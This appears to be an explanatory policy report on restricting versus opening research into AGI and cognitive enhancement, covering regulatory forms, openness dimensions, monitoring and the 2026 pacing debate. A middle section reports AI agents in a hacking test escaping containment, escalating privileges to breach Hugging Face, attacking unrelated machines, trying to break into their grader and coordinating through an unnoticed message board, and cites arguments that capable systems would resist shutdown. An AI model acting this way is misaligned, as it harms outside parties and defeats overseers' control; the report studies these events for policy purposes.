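# Restricting or opening research on dangerous AI and cognitive enhancement, and what each strategy needs to be able to see

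## Restriction, openness and secrecy defined

Some lines of research could kill millions of people if they went wrong or were misused. The two responses that recur in the literature are restriction and open research. Restriction means any binding rule that slows, forbids or sets conditions on a line of research. Open research means that scientists promptly publish their methods, results and progress for anyone to read, so that no government or company has to guess how far the others have got. Secrecy means keeping the existence, methods or results of research from rivals, governments and the public. Even a firm that announces a new system practises secrecy if it keeps the design to itself.

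In *Responses to catastrophic AGI risk*, a survey of the proposals up to that time, Sotala and Yampolskiy (2015) reserve "catastrophic" for risks of serious worldwide damage with ten million or more deaths. An existential risk is one that threatens human extinction. Writers have applied both terms to AI and cognitive enhancement.

### Two technologies

Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is an AI system that can do most intellectual work at least as well as people can. There is no agreed test for it. A dozen specialists once held a workshop largely to devise such tests, but Goertzel and Pitt (2012), in *Nine Ways to Bias Open-Source AGI Toward Friendliness*, report that they reached no definitive conclusion. Sotala and Yampolskiy describe a slow and a fast route from AGI to catastrophe. On the slow route, people hand more and more decisions to systems that do the work better and more cheaply,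 until nobody can take the decisions back. On the fast route, the systems quickly become far more numerous or far more intelligent, for instance because they improve their own software. Bostrom, in *Strategic Implications of Openness in AI Development*, distinguishes a control problem (how to build a system that does what its designers intend) from a political problem (how to get whoever commands such a system to use it for the common good). Solving the first would not necessarily solve the second, because a state or firm could fully control its system without using it for the common good.

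Cognitive enhancement means raising human mental ability above its normal range with drugs, brain devices, embryo selection or gene editing. An implant that gave a healthy person a memory beyond anything people normally have would count as enhancement, while a drug that restores a patient's failing memory is treatment. Sotala and Yampolskiy's discussion of enhancement is mostly about mind uploading, a hypothetical process that would move the information in a brain onto a computer. The definition used here excludes uploading.

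This report covers AI and cognitive enhancement together because they pose similar risks. Bill Joy, a former chief technologist of Sun Microsystems, linked the two fields in 2000, when he suggested giving up parts of AGI research along with parts of genetics and nanotechnology. Both could change who holds power. Sotala and Yampolskiy note that AGI might give the groups that control it overwhelming military, economic or political power, and they cite the bioethicist George Annas and colleagues, who feared that genetic engineering of people would end in war between modified and unmodified humans. Greater ability also speeds up all research, including dangerous research. Supporters of enhancement hope that abler people would solve problems that defeat us now, but Sotala and Yampolskiy observe that the same people would also find dangerous technologies easier to build. These could include AGI.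 In both fields, being first may be so valuable that competitors give up safety for speed, which is what "race" means in this literature.

### Forms of restriction

Rules differ in how much research they restrict. *Minimizing global catastrophic and existential risks from emerging technologies through international law* (Wilson 2013) proposes one treaty for bioengineering, nanotechnology and AI. This is possibly the most detailed scheme for AGI that Sotala and Yampolskiy found, and it includes several of the forms of rule below. One row refers to training compute, the total number of arithmetic operations (FLOP) used to train a model.

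| Form | What the rule does | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Publication limit | Lets the work go on but controls what researchers may print | The oversight of scientific publications in Wilson's proposed treaty |
| Review board | Makes a project wait for a panel's approval | The boards that oversee medical and social research at universities |
| Licensing | Reserves the work for permit holders, who can lose the permit | British licences for research on human embryos |
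| Threshold | Adds duties once a project passes a measured size | The European Union's AI Act, for general-purpose models above 10^25 FLOP of training compute |
| Moratorium | Stops the work for a time or until someone meets a condition | The temporary prohibition in Wilson's treaty, once experts agree that there is reasonable concern |
| Ban | Stops the work with no date for resuming it | The Biological Weapons Convention |

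Publication limits respond to an information hazard, which is harm that comes from true information becoming known. Wilson's leading case is the H5N1 bird flu virus that scientists engineered in 2011 to spread easily among ferrets. Many scientists defended the experiment as preparation for a natural mutation. Critics feared that the virus would escape, or that someone malicious would engineer a similar one. A review board could have addressed both fears by refusing the experiment. After the experiment, laboratory rules could guard only against escape, and the remaining way to hinder a copy was to limit what the scientists published.

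How restrictive a review board is depends on its powers. Yampolskiy had earlier proposed boards for AGI research, modelled on the university ones, with measures ranging from supervision to funding limits to complete bans. Safety research would be encouraged. The judge and legal scholar Richard Posner wanted a law under which a federal board would review projects in dangerous fields and forbid any that posed an undue risk to human survival.

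A rule can also restrict the inputs to research. The computer scientist Anthony Berglas proposed outlawing more powerful processors and destroying existing ones, but he has since decided that restricting hardware cannot work. The essayist Gwern Branwen made the more modest point that faster chips come from a few very expensive factories, which regulators could easily find. Such rules spare regulators from judging which ideas are dangerous, but they burden everyone else who wants a fast computer.

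Promises don't count as restrictions under this definition, because a restriction is binding. Joy suggested that scientists and engineers swear a kind of Hippocratic oath against work that could lead to machines displacing humanity. McGinnis replied in *Accelerating AI* (2010) that many would refuse the oath and that many governments would not let the others keep it.

### Dimensions of openness

Openness also has parts, which Bostrom treats as separate dimensions, each a matter of degree. In his 2017 journal paper, he judged most leading AI developers to be highly but not maximally open. To illustrate maximal openness, he described webcams and microphones running all day in the laboratory so that outsiders could listen to research conversations and management meetings.

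A laboratory is open about its science when it publishes its algorithms and findings. Researchers at Google, Facebook, Microsoft and Baidu regularly did this at conferences and on preprint servers when he wrote. Openness about source code goes further, because outsiders can then run the program and build on it. Those four companies had also released machine-learning platforms under open licences. A laboratory is open about data if it releases, say, the text or images its system learned from. Openness about safety methods might mean publishing a technique for keeping an advanced system under control. Openness about capabilities means telling people what a system can do today, for example by publishing its test results, and perhaps what its makers expect it to do next year. The remaining dimension is openness about goals, plans and governance, such as a pledge to develop advanced AI only for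 the common good.

Bostrom thinks openness about safety methods is unambiguously good as long as it does not reveal too much else, and that openness about goals is generally welcome. He is warier of openness about science, code and possibly capabilities, because it could tighten a race. His view of code also depends on when it is published, since code that a laboratory releases long before the critical stage would probably have spread by then anyway.

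Krakovna (2016), in *Clopen AI*, discussed Bostrom's argument before the journal published it, and distinguished technical information (papers, data, code) from strategic information (goals, forecasts, the membership of ethics boards). She argued that a neural network's results are hard to reproduce from a paper alone, because they depend on settings that are hard to tune and on the machines that run it. By contrast, anyone with enough computing power could run the full code of an AGI, and it would be hard to stop copies from spreading. She suggested that a developer might publish the code that specifies the system's goals and withhold the code that makes it good at achieving them. It is doubtful that this division would work in practice for systems whose goals emerge from training and are not written in readable code.

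Neither list has a separate entry for open weights, the release of a trained model's parameters, which are the numbers that training adjusts. Anyone with the parameters and the necessary hardware can run the model and alter it without repeating the training. A company can release the parameters but withhold its data and training methods, which is one reason why calling a laboratory simply "open" conveys little.

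### Restricted or unrestricted, visible or hidden

Restriction concerns what researchers may do, and openness concerns how much of it other people can see, so a government does not have to choose between them, though people often speak as if it did. Wilson's treaty, for example, allows for both public access to information and control over scientific publications. Research can be restricted or unrestricted, and in either case open or secret, and all four combinations have occurred.

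| | Visible | Hidden |
|---|---|---|
| **Restricted** | University medical studies, which need a review board's approval and whose results appear in journals | North Korea's nuclear weapons work before it left the Non-Proliferation Treaty in 2003 |
| **Unrestricted** | OpenCog, an AGI project that publishes its source code | OpenAI's GPT-4, released in 2023 without its size, training data or training compute |

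OpenCog, which Goertzel co-founded in 2008, is close to fully open. Anyone can read the code, criticise it or start a rival version. GPT-4's existence was public knowledge, but OpenAI kept its methods to itself, and no American law required the company to disclose them. Bostrom's 2017 paper had described openness as part of OpenAI's brand.

A covert project is a research programme hidden from those who would object to it, as North Korea's was. A company that conceals a risky experiment from its own government is running a covert project even if no law forbids the experiment. A project can also be both restricted and hidden without breaking a rule, since governments commonly run licensed and inspected work in secret. Goertzel and Pitt worry that a restriction might drive AGI development underground, out of sight of anyone who could notice the dangers. If that happened often, the main effect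 of a government's attempt to make research safer would be to make it harder to observe.

### Audiences for disclosure and tasks of monitoring

Calling research "visible" also requires saying who can see it, because rivals, governments and the public have different interests. A rival may copy the work or hurry to overtake it. A government may regulate the project or take it over, and Bostrom expects openness about capabilities to make a takeover more likely, because officials could see exactly when to step in. The public may object or vote. Bostrom notes that some developers might choose which audience to inform. Technocrats might prefer to talk to scientists and officials because of Europe's quarrel over genetically modified crops, while believers in direct democracy would want everyone to take part.

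Publishing reaches all three audiences at once. In confidential disclosure, a developer shows its research only to an inspector or regulator, who is not allowed to pass it on to rivals or the public. This arrangement is simplest when the government only oversees developers, and becomes awkward when it also runs a competing project.

Monitoring means gathering information about who is doing what research and how far they have got. It involves three tasks: finding a project, measuring its progress, and checking whether its owner keeps a stated rule, which is called verification. Success at one task does not guarantee success at the others. In early 2023, OpenAI was well known, but outsiders could not tell how much compute it had used to train GPT-4. An inspector can also verify that a project has stayed within a compute limit without knowing how capable the resulting model is.

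A government that restricts research depends mainly on finding projects and on verification, since a single undiscovered laboratory might be enough to defeat a ban. People who defend open research depend more on measurement, because they assume that published work shows where a rival stands. But a developer can publish freely and still keep its best system for internal deployment, meaning that it uses the model itself without releasing it. Making openness compulsory would not remove the difficulty, because somebody would have to verify compliance, and Krakovna thought it rather difficult to establish how much of its technical work a company really shares.

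### The debate up to 2015

Sotala and Yampolskiy's survey summarizes the older positions. Posner, Wilson and the sociologist James Hughes supported regulation of different strengths. Posner's board would cover dangerous science in general, but he thought efforts dedicated to AGI could wait while people gathered information. Hughes wanted state agencies and international cooperation like those that already existed for earlier technologies, and he opposed outlawing AGI because he thought the work would move to other countries. Wilson went furthest, proposing a treaty that would oblige states to regulate research, or temporarily prohibit it, once a body of experts found a reasonable level of concern.

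McGinnis rejected both prohibition and heavy regulation because he thought hostile states would continue anyway and nobody could verify that they had stopped. He wanted the United States to pay for "friendly AI", by which he meant AI that would not decide on its own to harm people. He argued that the government did not know enough to write requirements for such a system, or even to offer a prize for one. Panels of computer and cognitive scientists should therefore award grants, as the National Institutes of Health do in medicine, starting small and growing if the projects showed results. Shane Legg, later a co-founder of the AI company DeepMind, proposed a stricter version, in which an organisation would back safe-AGI teams as a venture capitalist backs start-ups and cut off those that made no significant progress.

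Funding of this kind leaves dangerous work legal and tries to let safer work get ahead of it. Bostrom calls the broader aim differential technological progress, which means holding back dangerous technologies and speeding up those that reduce the danger. Both review boards and grants can serve this aim. But Sotala and Yampolskiy point out that nobody knows which technologies to hold back and which to speed up. Building AGI early, on weak hardware, might make progress gradual and therefore safer, or it might bring the danger sooner, before anyone has worked out a safe design.

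Goertzel and Pitt favoured open-source development of AGI as an alternative to regulation. They distrusted self-appointed elites, expected many outside readers to catch errors that a closed team would miss, and doubted that a closed team could protect itself against defectors or a takeover by force. They conceded that terrorists might turn an open project into something terrible, and said their preference was intuitive rather than rigorously argued. The computer scientist Bill Hibbard also favoured open-source AGI, but he wanted international regulation too. Despite this disagreement about restriction, he and Goertzel both put their names to an article supporting a petition for transparent AI.

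Sotala and Yampolskiy favored regulation because they thought an AGI arms race would be one of the worst possible outcomes, but they did not claim to know which kind of regulation would work. They rejected broad relinquishment because no society had ever permanently given up so general and useful a technology. In *Mutually Assured Deregulation*, Abiri (2025) continues the dispute with McGinnis's line of thought. He criticizes the "Regulation Sacrifice", his term for the belief that a country gains security by dismantling safety oversight in order to lead in AI, and argues that security requires stronger rules.

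In 2015, Sotala and Yampolskiy wrote that mainstream academic opinion did not consider AGI a serious threat. By late 2026, frontier models, the most capable AI models at a given time, can work as agents that take long series of actions on computers by themselves, and some have escaped the environments built to contain them. LawAI, a legal research institute, reports that OpenAI, Anthropic, Meta and the UK's AI Security Institute disclosed serious containment failures within a few weeks of one another. In July, OpenAI agents escaped their test environment and compromised the infrastructure of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models.

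## The argument for slowing or restricting AGI research

Most versions of the argument for restricting AGI research rely on five claims, though few writers set all of them out:

1. Advanced AI may do harm that nobody can undo.
2. Work on controlling AI lags behind work on making it more capable.
3. Delaying the capability work would give the safety work time to catch up.
4. No developer can afford to slow down alone.
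5. A common rule that binds every developer is therefore necessary.

The first three claims are about whether a slowdown would help, and the fourth is about why competitors would not slow down on their own. Someone could accept all four and still reject the rule, for instance because it would restrain only the countries that obey it.

### Differential technological progress

The third claim applies Bostrom's principle of differential technological progress, which is to slow dangerous technologies and speed up protective ones so that the protective ones arrive first. If a method for making a lethal virus and a vaccine against that virus are both going to exist, it is much better to have the vaccine first. The eventual arrival of a dangerous technology is therefore no objection to slowing it down.

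Delaying capability research shortens the dangerous period only if it delays safety research by less. Suppose that AI becomes capable of irreversible harm at time *C*, and that developers learn to control such systems at a later time *S*. The dangerous period lasts *S* − *C*. A rule that delays capability work by *d* moves the first date to *C* + *d*, but it probably delays safety work too, because researchers need capable models to study. If a fraction *k* of the delay carries over to safety work, the dangerous period shrinks by (1 − *k*)*d*. A two-year delay would shorten it by eighteen months if *k* were a quarter, and not at all if *k* were one. Grants for safety research shorten the period by bringing *S* forward. Much of the dispute about restriction is about how large *k* is and how long the dangerous period would be without a delay.

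### Irreversible harm and the breach of Hugging Face

Sotala and Yampolskiy report an argument, made by the computer scientist Stephen Omohundro and by Bostrom, that extra resources help with almost any goal and that a system usually has to keep running to reach its goal. A capable system with an innocuous goal might therefore break into other machines, copy itself and resist being switched off. Software is easy to copy, so an escaped system could be running in many places before anyone noticed, which is one reason to think the harm might be irreversible.

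In July 2026, something happened that partly resembled these predictions. According to The Decoder's *Frontier AI developers urge international coordination to pace automated research*, OpenAI was running an internal test of GPT-5.6 Sol and a more capable unreleased model that was less likely to refuse harmful requests. The test used ExploitGym, which measures how well agents can exploit real software flaws. The agents found and exploited a previously unknown flaw in a cache proxy (a server that stores copies of files for other machines). They then gained higher privileges on the network until they reached a machine with internet access. OpenAI says the agents broke into Hugging Face because they were intent on solving the benchmark and had concluded that the site might host the solutions.

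METR, a Berkeley nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, published its own investigation in August. According to *Who gets to set AI's speed?* in The New Indian Express, the investigation found that the agents attacked computers unrelated to their task, sacrificed copies of themselves so that the group could succeed, and tried to break into the program grading them.

The blogger thezvi writes in *The Pacing of the Frontier* that OpenAI's models could communicate with one another through a shared message board during months of training, and that OpenAI detected this only after the breach.

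Dario Amodei, the chief executive of the AI company Anthropic, concedes in *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026) that the incident injured nobody and did minimal economic damage. But he worries that in six to twelve months, an equally misaligned but more capable swarm might take over the entire internet with a persistent botnet (a network of hijacked computers) and cause hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. He adds that similar but less severe incidents have happened across the industry, including at Anthropic.

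The breach is good evidence that agents will attack outside targets in pursuit of a narrow goal, as Omohundro and Bostrom predicted. It is weaker evidence of irreversible harm, because the damage was small. The conditions were also unusual, since the task was hacking and OpenAI had reduced at least one model's refusals. Alberto's *The AI Industry Has Finally Discovered the Hardest Test* suggests that this year's hacks may reflect negligence across the industry more than uncontrollable technology. If so, the obvious remedy is better security around tests, though a developer that cannot secure its tests is also a poor candidate for building more capable systems.

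### Whether safety work is falling behind

Anthropic invited METR's researchers to review its internal data and interview its staff. According to WPXI's *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns*, they estimated that Anthropic was improving its models' ability to do "well specified tasks" about twice as fast as a year earlier, and they believed that much of the acceleration came from AI itself. The extreme case is recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems build more capable successors with little or no human involvement. Anthropic said in June that this had not yet happened and was not inevitable, but that the human role was shrinking at every step of development.

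Safety work has no comparable measure, so the claim that it lags depends on indirect signs. One is the unnoticed message board. Another involves a standard way of supervising models, in which developers read the reasoning a model writes out while it solves a problem. In Business Today's *Sam Altman warns of AI takeover*, OpenAI's president Greg Brockman says this may become less effective as advanced models do more of their computation without writing it down. Anthropic also reports finding and fixing more than 18,000 internal security problems, according to Diario TI's *Amodei pide leyes para frenar la IA de frontera*. That figure could mean that security had fallen badly behind or that it is now catching up.

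A sceptic can reply that AI is less capable than it looks. Albergotti (2025), in *White House feud with Anthropic reveals broader AI safety concerns*, argued that models make leaps on hard problems but still stumble over simple tasks, so people would have to supervise most of their work for the foreseeable future. On that view, safety researchers have plenty of time. METR's finding that AI now speeds up its own development counts against this, but it covers only well-specified tasks, and supervision matters most on poorly specified ones.

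Better models could also speed up safety research, which might then keep pace with capabilities research. But legislatures and regulators would be no faster than before. If AI doubled the speed of all research, they would have half as long to respond to each new model.

### What a delay would buy

The first public calls for a pause came in 2023, and Amodei thinks they made little sense then because nobody could say what to do with the extra time. The models of the day could not act coherently as agents or deceive people to any significant degree, so he compares studying their alignment to studying human psychology by experimenting on bacteria. A pause would have delayed the models that safety researchers needed, so *k*, in the terms used above, was close to one. He now believes that current models offer much to study, and that an extra year or two before models become critically capable could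 greatly reduce the risk. Developers would spend the time on alignment, testing, running their operations more reliably, and interpretability, the study of what happens inside a model.

A year or two may not be enough. In *Developing AI Risk Management With the Same Ambition and Urgency*, Karnofsky (2024) warned that research alone could easily take decades to reach a mature understanding of AI's risks. He also thought that premature rules could be badly designed and obstruct progress. He proposed that companies adopt rough commitments early, of the form "if a model can do this, then we will take these precautions", and revise them often. His estimate is compatible with Amodei's only if developers can make AI acceptably safe long before they understand its risks well. Amodei seems to believe they can, and his argument depends heavily on it.

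Another objection is that hardware accumulates during a pause, a problem called hardware overhang. Suppose the largest training run a company can afford quadruples each year. After a two-year pause, its next run could be sixteen times as large as its last, and the resulting model might be far more capable than any its safety team had studied. Ideas also accumulate. UA.News' *A six-week pause and a "cap" on superintelligence* (2026) notes that Anthropic's smaller-scale research continues during its current delay and will recover some of the lost time.

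The objection is strong against a total stop that ends abruptly, but much weaker against a slower, continuous pace, which is what Amodei proposes. Without the pause, companies would have reached the same sixteenfold increase over the same two years, so the pause does not bring dangerous models any closer. It does remove the intermediate models on which researchers could have noticed problems while the problems were still small. Regulators could reduce that loss by lifting a pause in stages, with a limit on how much larger each run may be than the last. They could also limit the supply of chips, though this would hurt everyone else who uses them. Companies barred from training larger models also have less reason to buy more hardware, so the stockpile would probably grow more slowly than the example assumes.

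It is also hard to know which work to slow. Sotala and Yampolskiy's doubt about this applies within AI as well as between technologies, because a method that makes a model follow instructions more faithfully makes it both safer and a better product. Anthropic has already had to separate safety work from capabilities work. For 14 days after it trains a model that advances the frontier, it will not use that model for research aimed at making later models more capable, but it exempts work on alignment and security. The Tech Trenches blog post *Same Song, New Ticker* objects that the company decides for itself which research counts as safety work.

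One reply is to put conditions on the results of research instead of classifying the research itself. A regulator would not have to decide whether a training technique is "safety" or "capability" if a rule barred anyone from training or deploying a model above a certain level until they had shown adequate safeguards. Researchers could pursue any idea they liked below that level. This approach is somewhat less precise, since the rule would also hold back harmless uses of capable models.

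### What developers ask for, and what they have done alone

By 2026, the claim that no AI company can slow down alone came mostly from the companies themselves. In June, Anthropic said the world should have the option to slow or temporarily pause frontier development. According to an AFP report carried by Channels TV, Anthropic thought a real pause would require several major companies in several countries, above all the United States and China, to stop at the same time under rules everyone could verify. It expected this to be harder than nuclear arms control, because AI training is easier to hide than a missile silo.

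The next month, more than 1,200 employees of frontier AI companies signed a statement called "Pacing the Frontier". It asked the United States government to support an international effort to develop the tools for a pause, since every company and country is under pressure not to slow down alone. It did not call for a pause. The signatories included Amodei and OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki. Those quoted by The Decoder held quite different views. Danny Sawyer of Google expected deliberate pacing to be extremely difficult and possibly more harmful than helpful, but signed because he preferred a plan to a panicked reaction in a crisis. John Schulman, chief scientist at Thinking Machines, wanted laboratories to design the mechanisms voluntarily before the government stepped in.

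Amodei's September essay went further and asked companies to slow down. He said Anthropic would admit embedded evaluators, who are outside experts with access like an employee's, and urged governments to require the same of its rivals. Under his plan, companies in democracies would then agree on safety standards and limits on the rate of progress, with government support where competition law was an obstacle. Finally, democratic governments would seek agreement with authoritarian ones. According to Financial Express' *'We must slow the pace'* (2026), OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, agreed that "we need to pace the frontier", and Elon Musk said that Amodei was right.

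*We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 30 November 2026) calls a halt "both infeasible and undesirable" but outlines a law to govern the pace. Frontier companies would have to assess risks when they begin training a model or using it internally, and regulators could block models that posed an unacceptable risk. It also proposes slowing self-improvement by making companies wait 60 to 90 days before using a much more capable model to develop the next one. A qualified agency could extend the wait. If each generation of AI were building its successor, that wait would allow about four to six generations a year, compared with 26 under Anthropic's own 14-day rule. Neither rule limits how much each generation may improve on the last.

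In the same essay, Amodei announced that Anthropic had postponed pretraining its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January. Pretraining is the long first stage in which a model acquires its basic abilities. He said no incident had prompted the delay. Anthropic has moved dozens of technical staff to safety and security work, and more than a hundred others will follow.

OpenAI answered within hours with *People must remain in control of the future*. In it, Altman and Brockman argue for limits on how capable superintelligence becomes relative to people, but insist that OpenAI must keep building smarter AI. According to UA.News, the limits would rise in steps as safety methods improve, and a company would have to show that it had guarded against the risks of each level before moving to it. Altman and Brockman want common standards for the industry but do not explain what governments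 should do or what would happen to a company that broke the rules.

Altman had already told the United Nations Security Council in September that developers should not train AI systems without a strong case that the systems would remain under human control, according to The Tribune's *Human control must set limits on superintelligence, says OpenAIs Sam Altman*. Brockman described a narrower pause to Business Today, saying that OpenAI had halted a quarter of its production engineering projects so that engineers could work on a sprint to secure its systems.

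These pauses show that the fourth claim is too strong. Companies can slow down alone, and investors need not punish them for it. Anthropic's shares rose 15.9 per cent on the day it announced its delay, although Tech Trenches points out that index funds were obliged to buy the stock that day, so the rise is weak evidence of how investors judged the delay. But no company has shown that it can slow down for long. Amodei hopes to gain a year or two, and six weeks is about an eighth of one year. He calls even that substantial, because American companies are rarely more than a few months apart. A more defensible claim is that no developer can sustain a slowdown alone for long enough to matter.

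There are also reasons to discount the voluntary measures. Tech Trenches notes that nobody outside Anthropic saw the original training date, and that the company had already disclosed a delay of "more than a month" in an October filing for its share sale. The Tribune cites a Washington Post report that leading companies went on releasing advanced models while calling for a slowdown. One would expect roughly this behavior whether competition really prevented the companies from slowing down or they were not serious about doing so.

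### The case against a common rule

President Trump's main objection is that the country that wins in AI wins everything. The New Indian Express reports that he called fear of AI a "hoax" and asked when the leaders of an industry had ever sought regulation that would bankrupt them. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said that nothing else would matter if China took the lead. Other officials argue that any slowdown would risk giving China a decisive advantage, and that Anthropic overstates the danger by focusing on worst cases.

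Amodei's own figures partly support the objection about China. He says that American companies are rarely more than six to twelve months ahead of Chinese ones, so a slowdown of a year or two would erase the whole lead unless China slowed down too or the United States held it back. He proposes holding China back with tighter controls on chips and measures against the theft and copying of models. thezvi, in *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, thinks the American lead is larger than Amodei allows. But Rob Wiblin, who hosts a podcast for the careers charity 80,000 Hours, thinks it entirely possible that the Chinese government is stealing the parameters of American models. If it is, the United States has little lead to preserve and would lose little by slowing down to secure its models.

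A model of such a race by researchers at KU Leuven and the Future of Life Institute, which The New Indian Express describes, helps to locate the disagreement. Two players each choose whether to pause. Their choices depend on the capability gap between them, the advantage of winning, the cost of losing control of AI (which may exceed the value of winning) and their uncertainty about whether there is a prize at all. Four situations can result:

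| Situation | What the players do | What a common rule could add |
|---|---|---|
| Safe Harmony | Both pause | Little, since neither wants to race |
| Trust | Both would prefer to pause, but each fears that the other will not | A great deal, if each can check on the other |
| Subversion | The leader pauses while the laggard sprints | Little, unless the laggard's incentives change |
| Preemption | Both race | Little, since neither wants the rule |

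The last column is an inference from the descriptions of the four situations. The argument for a common rule is strongest under Trust. Trump and Bessent talk as if the advantage of winning were as large as possible, which leaves the least room for an agreement. Amodei's plan to restrict chips assumes Subversion, and in the researchers' model that situation ends when the laggard becomes more afraid of catastrophe, not when its supply of chips falls. If the model is right, sharing evidence about incidents such as the Hugging Face breach might do more to bring China into an agreement than export controls would. China's response has been hostile so far, with the state newspaper Global Times calling Amodei's proposal an attempt to curb Chinese development and preserve American hegemony.

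A common rule might also be unnecessary. If a company can hold back its own product when it finds a problem, without needing its rivals to do the same, the fourth claim fails. But the company can still train and use the model internally while the launch is delayed. OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face during an internal test, when one of the models was still unreleased, so being able to delay a launch would not have prevented the attack.

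Critics suspect Anthropic of trying to hold back its rivals. In 2025 David Sacks, then Trump's AI adviser, accused the company of "a sophisticated regulatory capture strategy based on fear-mongering". Regulatory capture means that an industry, or its leading firm, comes to control the rules meant to restrain it. Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, accepts that a commercial race makes AI more dangerous, but he observes that Anthropic is winning that race and asks whether the industry should police itself. A rule that slows every frontier company equally would tend to keep the leader ahead. Suspicion grew in October, when a draft bill that Anthropic had been promoting in Congress leaked and one of the company's senior lobbyists promised to revise it.

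Albergotti, who covers technology for Semafor, judged that Amodei and his colleagues were not faking their fears. The economist Alex Tabarrok has argued that real regulatory capture happens slowly and mostly in private, whereas the debate over AI is public. Amodei's outline would also exempt smaller companies and leave developers liable for damage they cause, which one would not expect from a firm trying to protect itself. None of this proves what his motives are, but they matter less to the five claims than to who should write the rule. Karpf's criticism is a reason for governments to set the pace themselves, and Amodei too now says that self-regulation is not enough.

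Some critics think the companies ask for too little. thezvi wants Amodei to say whether he would favour an indefinite pause if every relevant party joined it, and doubts that an uncooperative company would find risk reports hard to game. Wiblin thinks that unless development slows while models are near human level, developers will more likely than not produce misaligned superintelligence that can hide its misalignment. He would like Congress to act, but a binding law would probably need 67 votes in the Senate and 290 in the House to overcome Trump's veto. Public opinion is a smaller obstacle, since the polls he cites show that four in five Americans would keep safety rules even if they slowed development.

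### Whether a law can define its target

Goertzel and Pitt objected that AGI cannot be defined well enough to regulate. Officials would need a test for whether a project counts as AGI, and there is no agreed test. Developers could avoid a narrow definition by describing their projects as something else, while a broad definition would cover a great deal of ordinary software.

The usual answer is that a law can restrict AGI research without defining AGI, by using something measurable that tends to accompany the danger, most commonly training compute. Training the kind of network behind current language models takes roughly six operations per parameter for each token (a word or piece of a word) in the training text. A model with 200 billion parameters and 10 trillion tokens of text would therefore need about 1.2 × 10^25 operations, just over the threshold in the European Union's AI Act. A company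 can calculate this before training begins, so the rule can apply before the model exists. The Act treats the threshold as a presumption, and a developer above it may argue that its model does not pose the relevant risks. The European Commission can also add models below the threshold.

Compute is an imperfect proxy, because better methods get more capability from the same number of operations, and because the danger also depends on what people do with a model after training it. In the Hugging Face case, the models' access to tools and reduced refusals mattered as well as their size. Amodei prefers capability thresholds set by a qualified government agency, but he proposes no values. OpenAI suggests perplexity, a measure of how well a model predicts text. If a model assigns probability *p*ᵢ to each of the *N* tokens that actually come next, its perplexity is exp(−(1/*N*) Σ ln *p*ᵢ). A score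 of 10 means the model is as uncertain, on average, as if it were choosing among ten equally likely tokens, and lower scores are better. Pachocki concedes that laboratories calculate it differently, which makes their scores hard to compare. Perplexity also measures only prediction, not abilities such as breaking into a server.

Goertzel and Pitt's objection therefore succeeds against a law that simply forbids "AGI". It is much less effective against a law that sets a threshold for closer inspection, since such a law can work despite mistakes in both directions as long as someone reviews the cases near the line. Altman, Brockman and their colleague Ilya Sutskever took a similar view in 2023. They wanted strict standards only for systems far above the technology of the time, according to The Decoder's *openai bosses share some thoughts on how to control a superintelligence*. They did not think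 such standards could stop AI altogether. Antena 3's *Echipa din spatele ChatGPT face apel la reglementare* quotes them as saying that stopping it would take something like a global surveillance regime, and that even this might fail.

### Paying for safety instead

McGinnis proposed instead that the government fund safe AI and leave the rest of the field alone. In the earlier calculation, his grants would bring *S* forward and leave *C* where it is. His policy avoids several of the difficulties above because it doesn't require a definition of AGI that would stand up in court, an agreement with China or a way to catch cheats. Mistakes would also do less harm than under a ban, because a panel that backs the wrong project wastes some money, whereas a badly drafted ban could stop useful research everywhere.

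The weakness of funding research through small grants is scale. Starting this way was reasonable in 2010, when few people expected AGI soon, but in November 2026 Anthropic alone raised about $81 billion by selling shares to the public. A small programme of peer-reviewed grants would have to outpace companies with that much money, and some of its findings would help them build more capable models. Funding also works slowly if Karnofsky is right that research could take decades to mature.

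Grants and restrictions are compatible, and differential technological progress calls for both. McGinnis's doubt about verification also applies to Anthropic's proposal for a pause, because the proposal would have companies stop only under rules that everyone could verify.

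## The argument over restricting cognitive-enhancement research

The best-known argument against making people smarter, set out by the philosophers Ingmar Persson and Julian Savulescu in 2008, is that people's abilities may outgrow the moral character that keeps them in check. It resembles the argument against AGI, which is that AI's abilities may outgrow the safety research that keeps them in check.

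### Persson and Savulescu's argument

Harris (2010), in *Moral Enhancement and Freedom*, quotes their own summary of the argument before attacking it. In plainer words, it runs:

1. It is much easier to do great harm than to do an equal amount of good.
2. Scientific progress allows ever smaller groups, and even individuals, to harm millions of people, and cognitive enhancement would speed that progress up.
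3. In a population of billions, a few people are bound to want to do such harm unless humanity becomes much more moral.
4. Moral enhancement on that scale is impossible now and unlikely in the near future.
5. Scientific progress is therefore in one respect for the worse, and cognitive enhancement adds to the harm until people find and apply an effective form of moral enhancement.

Moral enhancement here means improving people's motives. Persson and Savulescu regard altruism and a sense of justice as the core of morality. They think both have a biological basis, so drugs or genetic changes might one day strengthen them.

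A few people matter so much because small individual risks add up across a large population. Suppose a million people are able to start a catastrophe, and each has a one-in-a-million chance of trying in any given year. The chance of at least one attempt that year is 1 − (1 − 10⁻⁶)^1,000,000, or about 63 per cent. If moral enhancement halved everyone's inclination to try, the chance would still be 39 per cent. Lowering it to one per cent would require reducing everyone's inclination a hundredfold. The figure of a million is consistent with *Getting Moral Enhancement Right*, in which Persson and Savulescu (2011) expect that perhaps millions of people will gain the power to destroy life on Earth this century. Oxford Martin School's *Too Smart for Our Own Good* quotes their earlier warning that education alone, without drugs or implants, might soon put this power in the hands of "a single satanic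 character".

In 2008 they drew only a mild restriction from all this. They said there was a reason not to support cognitive enhancement in the foreseeable future, but granted that there were also reasons in its favour and did not try to decide which were stronger. They expected research into cognitive enhancement to continue and asked that research into moral enhancement go with it. They did not propose a ban, a moratorium or a licence. But they thought that safe and effective moral enhancement, if anyone developed it, should be obligatory for everyone.

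Harris nevertheless thought Persson and Savulescu wanted to put cognitive enhancement on hold, and pointed to a passage where they called the added risk unacceptable without moral enhancement of everyone. They deny wanting this, and say it would hardly be coherent to hold back science that might be needed to find moral enhancements in time. But they also speculate that technological development has been for the worse on balance since about the middle of the twentieth century, and will remain so until people can handle its products responsibly. Harris's reading is understandable, because someone who believed that would have a strong reason to delay anything that speeds up technology.

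### Whether harming is easier than helping

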